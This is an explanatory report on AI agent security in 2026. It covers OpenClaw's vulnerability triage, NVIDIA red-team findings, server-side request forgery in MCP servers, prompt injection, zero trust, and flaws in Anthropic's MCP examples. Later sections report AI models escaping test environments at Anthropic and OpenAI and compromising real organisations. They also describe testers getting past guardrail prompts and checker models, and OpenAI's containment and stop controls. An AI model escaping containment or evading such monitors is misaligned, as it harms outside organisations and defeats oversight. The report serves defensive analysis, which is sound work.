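Steinberger counted 1,309 security reports to OpenClaw between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The project published 535 of them as advisories and closed 746 (57%) as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports that claimed a critical flaw. Steinberger blames much of this on people who want credit for finding a flaw in a famous project. He cites, for example, a report that an agent could run commands, which it was built to do.

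OpenClaw's maintainers judge whether a report is valid by their own definition of what the software should protect against. The documentation assumes "one trusted operator" for each installation. The maintainers reject a report if it depends on several hostile people sharing one agent, or if it shows only that text can manipulate the model without getting past any other protection. This resembles Anyscale's reasoning about Ray and has the same weakness, because an owner who lets colleagues message the agent may never have read the definition. But OpenClaw's maintainers didn't use their definition to avoid having a login. The first version under the new name removed the option to run without one, while Anyscale took two years to add an optional login to Ray.

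ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that a September audit by the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity and none critical, and that the project fixed everything it could act on. The audit was not entirely independent, because it was part of an OpenAI programme and Steinberger had announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026).

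OpenClaw's defaults are now a mix of strict and permissive. It creates a token during set-up even if only the local machine can reach the installation. In most chat apps, the agent replies to a stranger with a code and ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. A newer edition of OpenClaw's *Security* adds that container images, despite the localhost default, accept outside connections, as many MongoDB images do.

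By default the agent can also run commands without asking its owner. The documentation describes this as a deliberate choice for a personal assistant. It is convenient, but it leaves few further obstacles for anyone who gets past the login.

Steinberger has complained that critics test OpenClaw in unrealistic conditions. In *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. He objected that they had disabled guardrails and given the agents broad powers without a sandbox, which limits what a program can touch. His objection about the guardrails is fair, but the one about the sandbox is weaker because, according to the project's own documentation, owners have to turn it on themselves.

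### Agents that a provider runs

People who use an agent on a provider's servers avoid most of these mistakes because the provider chooses which networks the agent listens on, installs the updates and operates the login. But they depend on security they can't inspect, and an intruder at the provider might reach many customers at once. A careless owner of an OpenClaw installation mostly endangers their own accounts and those of people they deal with.

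Neither arrangement changes what the connected accounts allow an agent to do. Someone who takes over a user's login with the provider may be able to read the user's mailbox through the agent, just as they could through an open control panel. Users therefore have the same reason in both cases to connect few accounts and grant narrow permissions. Unit 42 gives the example of an agent that reads email to prepare for meetings and doesn't need permission to send it.

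Unit 42 considers remote MCP servers, which provide tools for agents to call, generally safer than local ones if the user trusts the organisation that runs them. It describes local servers downloaded from GitHub as "essentially code you don't control". The owner of a laptop can delete such a program or cut off its network access, but they don't know what it does unless they review the code at every update.

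### Only staff can reach it

People also use personal agents at work. Cruz matched exposed OpenClaw installations to the organisations that owned their addresses and found some in healthcare, finance, government and insurance. An address doesn't show whether the agent handled real business or someone was only experimenting with it. Even an agent on a private server can create problems for a company once an employee connects it to their work email.

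Companies that deliberately deploy agents usually keep them on the internal network, behind a firewall. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes what the company's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, learned from testing several agents over six months. The most common failure was a lack of control over who could use an agent. Several agents held one person's credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network.

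Suppose a payroll manager connects an agent to the payroll system and adds it to the company chat. An intern asks it what the directors earn. The agent looks up the answer with the manager's credentials, so the payroll system records an ordinary request from the manager. The firewall has worked, since only staff reached the agent, but the company has wrongly assumed that anyone allowed on its network is allowed to use everything on it.

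NVIDIA's testers often went beyond asking questions and obtained the credentials themselves, which they used outside the agent. That is worse for the owner, because removing the intern from the chat wouldn't stop someone who already had a copy of the manager's token. Somebody would have to notice the problem and replace the token.

The team recommends that each agent answer only people its owner has explicitly approved and act with the permissions of the person asking. Under the second rule, the intern's question would fail even if the intern could message the agent. The testers found that agents that ignored unauthorised users were significantly harder to attack. NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or what share failed, so its findings show that the problem recurs but not how widespread it is. NVIDIA also makes one of the sandboxes it recommends.

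Blocking an agent's outgoing connections, except to an approved list of destinations, also helped. The testers then had to do everything through conversation with the agent, which was slower and less reliable. Agents still revealed passwords in the chat, so NVIDIA advises companies to keep long-lived credentials out of an agent's reach and to give it a short-lived token for each task.

The most common protection NVIDIA's testers found was an instruction telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking the first. They routinely got past both. Newer models were harder to manipulate, but testers with enough time and skill could still manipulate nearly all of them. A rule that the payroll system enforces doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

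### Network position as a permission

A program inside a company network can contact systems that outsiders can't, and some of those systems respond to any request from inside. The program's location therefore works as a permission, although nobody granted it and it isn't on any access list. An outsider, or an employee without the right access, can use that permission by getting the program to send requests for them.

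Five organisations recently fixed a flaw of this kind in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*). Each server accepted all or part of an address from an agent and sent a request to it without properly checking where it led. Whoever directed the agent could choose the destination, including systems inside the network. This is server-side request forgery, which Bishop Fox had also found in Ray.

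Google's flaw, rated 8.0 out of 10 for severity, was in a tool that connects agents to databases. The fix checks destinations against lists of allowed and blocked addresses. JPMorgan's server searched documentation and had two tools for fetching pages. One checked each address against an approved list, but the other fetched any address it received.

JPMorgan had adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller, so Amazon's version didn't need this check. In ShadowMQ, developers copied a flaw along with the code. Here the original appears to have been safe and the flaw came with a new feature, so a review of the original project wouldn't have found it.

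Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who reported all five flaws, had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would make the same mistake. The five cases fit his prediction, and they vary enough that a single copied error is unlikely to explain them. He was looking for the mistake, however, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common it is. Most of the details also come from him, though Google's advisory credits him. According to Mohiuddin, five US federal government MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had unresolved findings in October.

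A login on the MCP server would reduce the number of people who could exploit such a flaw, but it wouldn't remove the flaw. An employee who is allowed to search the documentation could still use the server to contact a system they aren't allowed to use. Either the server has to limit where it sends requests, or the internal systems have to stop trusting requests based on where they come from, and doing both is safer.

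### Trusted callers and untrusted text

An agent can also receive instructions from someone who never contacts it directly. If its owner asks for a summary of the day's email, the agent reads text from anyone who knows the owner's address, and one of those messages may contain instructions meant for the agent. The model receives both the owner's request and the stranger's message as text and may follow the wrong one, a problem called prompt injection. The OpenClaw documentation warns that this can happen even if only the owner can message the agent, so a login can't prevent it. Unit 42 states that no current method can block every such attempt, because a language model can't perfectly separate instructions from the material it is processing. Owners can limit the damage by removing tools that a task doesn't need or by allowing the agent to read only from approved websites. OpenClaw's developers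 also suggest giving outside text to a second agent that has no tools and passes a summary to the main one. The second agent can't act on any instructions in the text, though its summary could still mislead the main agent.

### Checking every request

Security specialists call the alternative to trusting a network "zero trust". Rose describes the general design in the NIST publication that advised companies to protect each resource separately. A checkpoint in front of each system or group of systems evaluates who sent a request, what device they are using and what they want, then allows or refuses access to that one resource. Requests from the office network get no special treatment.

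Google adopted this approach for its own staff in a project called BeyondCorp. Employees open internal applications through a gateway that checks their account and their device. The check is the same in a Google office as in a café. Staff can work from anywhere without first joining a private network, in return for the extra checks.

In the payroll example, the agent would have to identify the intern and pass that identity on with the request. The payroll system would then withhold the directors' pay because the intern isn't allowed to see it. If an internal system required a valid login from every caller, it would also block most requests that someone had tricked a neighbouring server into sending.

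Identifying the caller is harder with agents than with people, because a system needs to know both which agent is calling and on whose behalf. Unit 42 considers agent identity an unsolved problem. OAuth doesn't cover agents that operate a computer and its browser as a person would. If the user has already logged in to a website, the agent works inside that session, and the website has no obvious way to tell the agent from the user. Unit 42 therefore recommends detailed logs of what each agent does.

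Agents also work for longer than most programs that people log in to. The Trail of Bits audit of OpenClaw found that permissions sometimes failed to carry over from one step of a task to the next. It concluded that the software needs to recheck permissions while an agent is running, so that when an owner withdraws someone's access, the tasks already under way also stop. If the software checked permissions only at the start, a task that a colleague began at nine could run all afternoon even if the payroll manager removed the colleague's access at noon.

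Zero trust does little about prompt injection. If a malicious email gets the manager's agent to send salary records to a stranger, the request comes from the right agent, with the right credentials, on the right device. The checkpoint has no basis for blocking it unless a rule limits where salary records may go.

### What the checks cost

To check every request, a company must first know what it owns. It needs an identity for each person, device and agent, and a list of what each may use. It has to update the list whenever people change jobs. Old internal systems often have no login, so the company must replace them or put a checkpoint in front of them. The checkpoints can fail, which could stop staff from using systems that are otherwise working.

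Strict controls also make agents less useful. An agent that asks for approval at each step saves its owner little time, and people who face many such requests may start approving them without reading them. Unit 42 says companies have to find the smallest set of controls that doesn't ruin their return on investment. It advises them to start with the simplest policies and revisit them every eight weeks, because agents are changing so quickly.

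A small company could reasonably start with its agents instead of rebuilding its whole network. One change is to limit who may message the payroll agent, which addresses the failure NVIDIA encountered most often. Another is to give the agent a payroll account with fewer permissions, which would also help against the prompt injection.

### The case for keeping a local tool simple

Most of these burdens make no sense for a tool that only one person uses, such as the order tool when it ran on the analyst's laptop. Extra protection can even make a tool worse for people who were already safe, as happened with OpenClaw. Steinberger wrote that most of the hardening addressed multi-user threats that most people who run the agent never encounter. Some of those people lost features that had worked well on their laptop or desktop. The project went ahead with the hardening because companies were by then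 using OpenClaw for real work.

That decision has since become easier to defend because, according to ClawBeat, OpenClaw 2.0 lets several people work with one agent in a shared session. But Steinberger had written in the spring that OpenClaw is "built for one trusted person per agent" and that people who share an agent share its access to tools. A team can use the new feature safely only if its members would trust each other with everything the agent can do.

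Even a simple tool can protect itself by creating its own token, as MCP Inspector now does, although the order tool wouldn't have needed one until the analyst moved it to the shared server.

This move was dangerous because the analyst had to change only two settings, neither of which referred to a login. OpenClaw now refuses connections if its owner hasn't set up a valid way to log in. The analyst could have written a similar rule into the order tool on the first day, so that it ran without a login on the laptop but wouldn't accept network connections until someone added one. The colleagues would have waited a little longer for the tool, and the developer at the second company would have copied the rule along with the rest of the code.

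## What AI labs assume about their own tools and systems

AI labs publish tools that other companies use to build agents, and they also run agents on their own systems. A lab that publishes a tool has to decide how much protection to build in and how much to leave to the user, as Anyscale did with Ray. A lab that runs agents relies, like any company, on its internal network, its suppliers and its test environments. But an intruder could find more at a lab, including unreleased models and the code behind them.

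### The SQLite example

When Anthropic introduced MCP, it also published example servers that connect AI models to files, databases and online services. Anthropic calls them reference implementations. According to their instructions, they are meant to teach developers how MCP works and aren't ready for production use.

One example MCP server let an AI model query SQLite, a small database that many programs use to store data on a single machine. In June 2025 Trend Micro reported that the server had an SQL injection flaw, an old and well-understood mistake in which a program mixes outside text into its database commands, so that the text can change what the commands do. In Trend Micro's scenario, a stranger uses the flaw to plant instructions among a company's support tickets, and an AI agent that later works through the tickets sends customer data to the stranger. Keeping the MCP server on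 a private network wouldn't prevent the attack, because the stranger only has to submit a ticket.

Anthropic archived the server on 29 May 2025, shortly before Trend Micro reported the flaw. Anthropic replied that the archived code was out of scope and that it did not plan to fix the flaw.

Trend Micro wrote that people had copied the SQLite server's code more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it. However, GitHub counts copies of a whole repository, and this one held many examples. The figure shows that the collection was popular, but it doesn't measure how many companies ran the server or used it with real data.

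Anthropic's position is defensible because its label was accurate, a publisher can't maintain every demonstration forever, and a fix to the original wouldn't have reached existing copies. But Anthropic published the code for developers to learn from, so an unsafe pattern was likely to spread, and a copy can easily lose the label while keeping the flaw. The standard fix for SQL injection is also small. A corrected example would have helped everyone who copied it afterwards and shown the owners of older copies what to change.

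Anthropic did fix MCP Inspector, which it still maintained. Whether a tool was still maintained seems to explain the difference better than how serious the flaw was. But the owner of a copy may not know that the original is no longer maintained.

Labs and maintainers have also rejected reports about software they do maintain, because the software was working as they intended. Examples include Anthropic's reply to OX Security about permanent permissions and the Model Context Protocol project's policy on local servers that run code. Without such rules, maintainers would have to treat many intended features as flaws.

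Such an answer is fair if the people at risk know about the behaviour and can change it. Someone who grants a permanent permission has at least made a choice, although they may not have realised what a malicious server could do with it. The customers in Trend Micro's scenario were given no such choice and had probably never heard of MCP.

### What Anthropic leaves to the operator

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* is its current guide for people who run its programming agent, Claude Code, or build agents with the same software. The guide acknowledges the risk of prompt injection. Claude Code's built-in protections include permission rules, which can allow an action, block it or make the agent ask first, and a sandbox mode, which can restrict the files and networks its commands reach.

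The operator has to supply most of the remaining protections. The guide recommends running the agent in an isolated environment, limiting it to approved destinations, giving it only the files it needs and logging its traffic. It presents these measures as options because a developer with a laptop has different needs from a company that processes customers' data. But a set-up that begins on a developer's laptop may later be used to serve a company's customers, as with databases.

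Anthropic's most useful advice here is to keep stored credentials in a separate program, called a proxy, outside the agent's environment. The agent then can't reveal the credentials, because it never has them. If the analyst had built the order tool this way, the agent would have sent its query without a password, and the proxy would have added the password and passed the query on to the database.

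The agent could still use the password for anything the proxy allowed. So could any other program that reached the proxy, unless the proxy checked its callers. In the guide's container example, the agent and proxy communicate through a channel on the same machine, so other machines on the network can't connect. An operator who moved the proxy to a shared server would need to add a login, which the guide doesn't discuss.

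The guide states what its measures can't do. An agent can send data to any destination on the approved list. Read-only access to a code folder can expose passwords, and the guide lists ten groups of files to check for before granting access. Malicious code may be able to get around the network limits of the lightest sandbox. These warnings are far more specific than "not for production use", but they help only operators who read the guide and have time to follow it.

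### The intrusion through Anthropic's suppliers

Cathedral, a security startup, announced that in an October 2026 test its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used. Chowdhary (2026) lists the affected systems in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* as sales, human resources and IT.

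Cathedral and Anthropic agree on much of what happened. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Cathedral said it had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the intruders hadn't reached its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

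Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Cathedral, a startup that sells security, benefits from a dramatic result, and Anthropic, which filed to go public that same month, had reasons to play it down.

AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a brief news summary, adds that Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic shut off the access the same day. It is unclear how much the monitoring missed, or how far a hostile group would have got by the time Anthropic responded.

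If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its business software and its models held, which supports the zero-trust approach. But the intrusion doesn't show how strong the separation was, because public information doesn't establish how hard Cathedral's agents tried to cross it.

Software written by other companies exposed the salary records. Any product connected to an internal network can expose data on that network, and customers usually can't inspect those products closely. A supplier can also be breached through its own suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* links outsiders' access to a restricted Anthropic model to a breach at Mercor, a company that handles data for AI developers. It traces that breach to one at LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests to AI models.

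LiteLLM is also one of four existing programs that Anthropic's deployment guide suggests as a credential proxy. Keeping passwords in one guarded place is usually better than giving a copy to every agent, but it makes the proxy an attractive target, and the operator has to trust whoever wrote the proxy.

### Test environments that weren't isolated

Labs also rely on the reverse of the internal-only assumption when they test dangerous abilities, assuming that a model inside a test environment can't reach anything outside it. Anthropic and OpenAI both found in 2026 that this was false.

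On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had left test environments and compromised real organisations. The Record reports that Anthropic found the incidents in a review prompted by a similar one at OpenAI. The affected organisations hadn't noticed, and Anthropic had contacted all but one of them when it published.

Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the tests. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the instructions told the models that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the live internet. Anthropic reports that neither company knew this until additional monitoring revealed it. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for at least two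 months.

The mistake resembles Metro's misleading start-up message in that someone wrote down an assumption about the network and nobody checked it. The false statement may have done additional harm in Anthropic's tests, because a model that relied on it would have treated a real company's computers as part of the exercise.

The tests ran on equipment separate from Anthropic's internal systems and customer data, which protected Anthropic but not outside organisations. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that Anthropic promised more real-time monitoring and stronger controls in its own and its partners' environments. Anthropic didn't commit to full air-gapping, meaning no connection to other networks. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, told CRN that air-gapping was no longer really optional.

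The OpenAI incident that prompted this review also took place in July, during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them offline and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and some of Hugging Face's systems. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident as a sign that more capable systems bring growing risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind.

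### The September pause

A month later, a research model at OpenAI reached the internet again. OpenAI blamed a configuration error and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated. On 18 November, it described the pause and its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the fullest timeline. OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. The access was limited, but the error was still there in late September, even though OpenAI had been strengthening its isolation since July.

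OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers, so that a mistake in one wouldn't be enough to connect a model to the internet. It had already made other changes after the July incident. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access, inside several barriers that teams of its own strongest models continually try to get through. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the job.

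Another system, Control Room, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. OpenAI attributes the delay to permission checks whose results the system stores briefly, and is working to remove it. The 35 seconds don't include any time before the instruction. In September, most of the two and a half hours passed after a person had started looking, so the automatic pause may matter more than the speed of the stop.

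Two features of Control Room address problems that recur in more ordinary software. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on every researcher remembering to add a stop function to their own program. If Control Room fails, the most capable research models stop producing output. By contrast, Langflow's faulty check on MCP requests let callers in.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach. Such a claim would have been hard to believe after two failures in three months.

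### Reviews for models as their audience widens

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. The table shows how the main protections change, according to 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | No live internet during training | Isolation and monitoring |
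| Staff use | Employees, for real work | The internet, Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | People and organisations outside OpenAI | Whatever users connect | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI thinks alignment alone can't yet be relied on to prevent harm during research, so it depends on isolation at that stage. Research can also involve larger set-ups than the public ever uses, such as OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents working together on a famous mathematical problem about the flow of fluids.

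OpenAI calls the move to staff use a major change in risk. The employees may be trustworthy, but the model gains access to the systems OpenAI uses to build everything else. A company would be most tempted to make the internal-only assumption at this step, because every user is an employee.

Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how it behaves. Staff who use OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, must by default use a checker that sends risky actions back to them. OpenAI continues monitoring, particularly for data leaving the company.

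Nobody reviewed the order tool this way when its users or permissions changed. If somebody had asked each time who could reach it and what it could do, they would probably have noticed the missing login.

It is much less clear whether OpenAI reviews its internal tools this way. Suppose a researcher builds a search tool for a team of twenty, and a year later somebody connects it to an agent that every employee uses. The tool now has far more users, but the agent's model may already have passed its review for staff use. Since no model has moved to a new stage, nothing in the published process would clearly trigger another review. The September incident also began with a configuration error, which a model review might well have missed.

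OpenAI's continual tests of its barriers partly address the problem, because they examine infrastructure directly and aren't timed to new models. They would be most likely to find a route out of a research environment and less likely to find an internal database that any employee's agent can query, which is closer to what NVIDIA's testers found.

Some of OpenAI's other commitments come closer to covering tools. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets European and other legal requirements. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its report on a model if new integrations raise the risk. Connecting a model to a powerful internal tool could qualify, but the framework is concerned with catastrophes. Blockport gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, so a leak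 of something like a salary table would fall far below it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) run continues. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that industries such as aviation use, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". Such a document could list every system a model can reach and explain why each is safe. At least for training, this would catch more problems than a review of the model alone.

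Anthropic's July disclosure promised changes to test environments, including those of partners, and its deployment guide covers what customers should do. Neither describes a review that starts when an internal tool gains new users. Anthropic may well have one, since companies seldom publish their internal security procedures, partly because a detailed list of internal tools and their permissions would help attackers.

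### What outsiders can't see

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the labs. California is now disputing whether OpenAI has disclosed enough, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November 2026. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reports the state's allegation that experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times. According to the suit, OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents (Focal News, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*, 2026).

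If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, the public had heard about roughly a third of these events. No court has tested these allegations, and "escape" could cover anything from a brief connection to a break-in at another company. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint as accusing OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". A state with the power to issue subpoenas says it can't get a full count, so researchers who rely on company blog posts are unlikely to get one.

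Official statements can also confuse internal models with released ones. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces a demand from 15 states, says the July incident involved an experimental model that OpenAI "released". According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI had no plans to release. The error matters because stricter rules on public releases wouldn't have prevented the incident.

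OpenAI has allowed some outside scrutiny. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the July incident. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. This is better than letting the team responsible for the failure decide, but everyone who decides still works for OpenAI.

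In November OpenAI also began letting outside researchers work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants. They are to examine how well models are aligned and how well safeguards and monitoring work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

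Even with generous access, assessors who looked only at models would miss a lab's internal tools. To find out whether those tools rely on the internal-only assumption, assessors would need a list of them, each tool's permissions and a record of when its users changed. A lab could share this in confidence, and the assessors could publish how many tools lacked a login without naming any.
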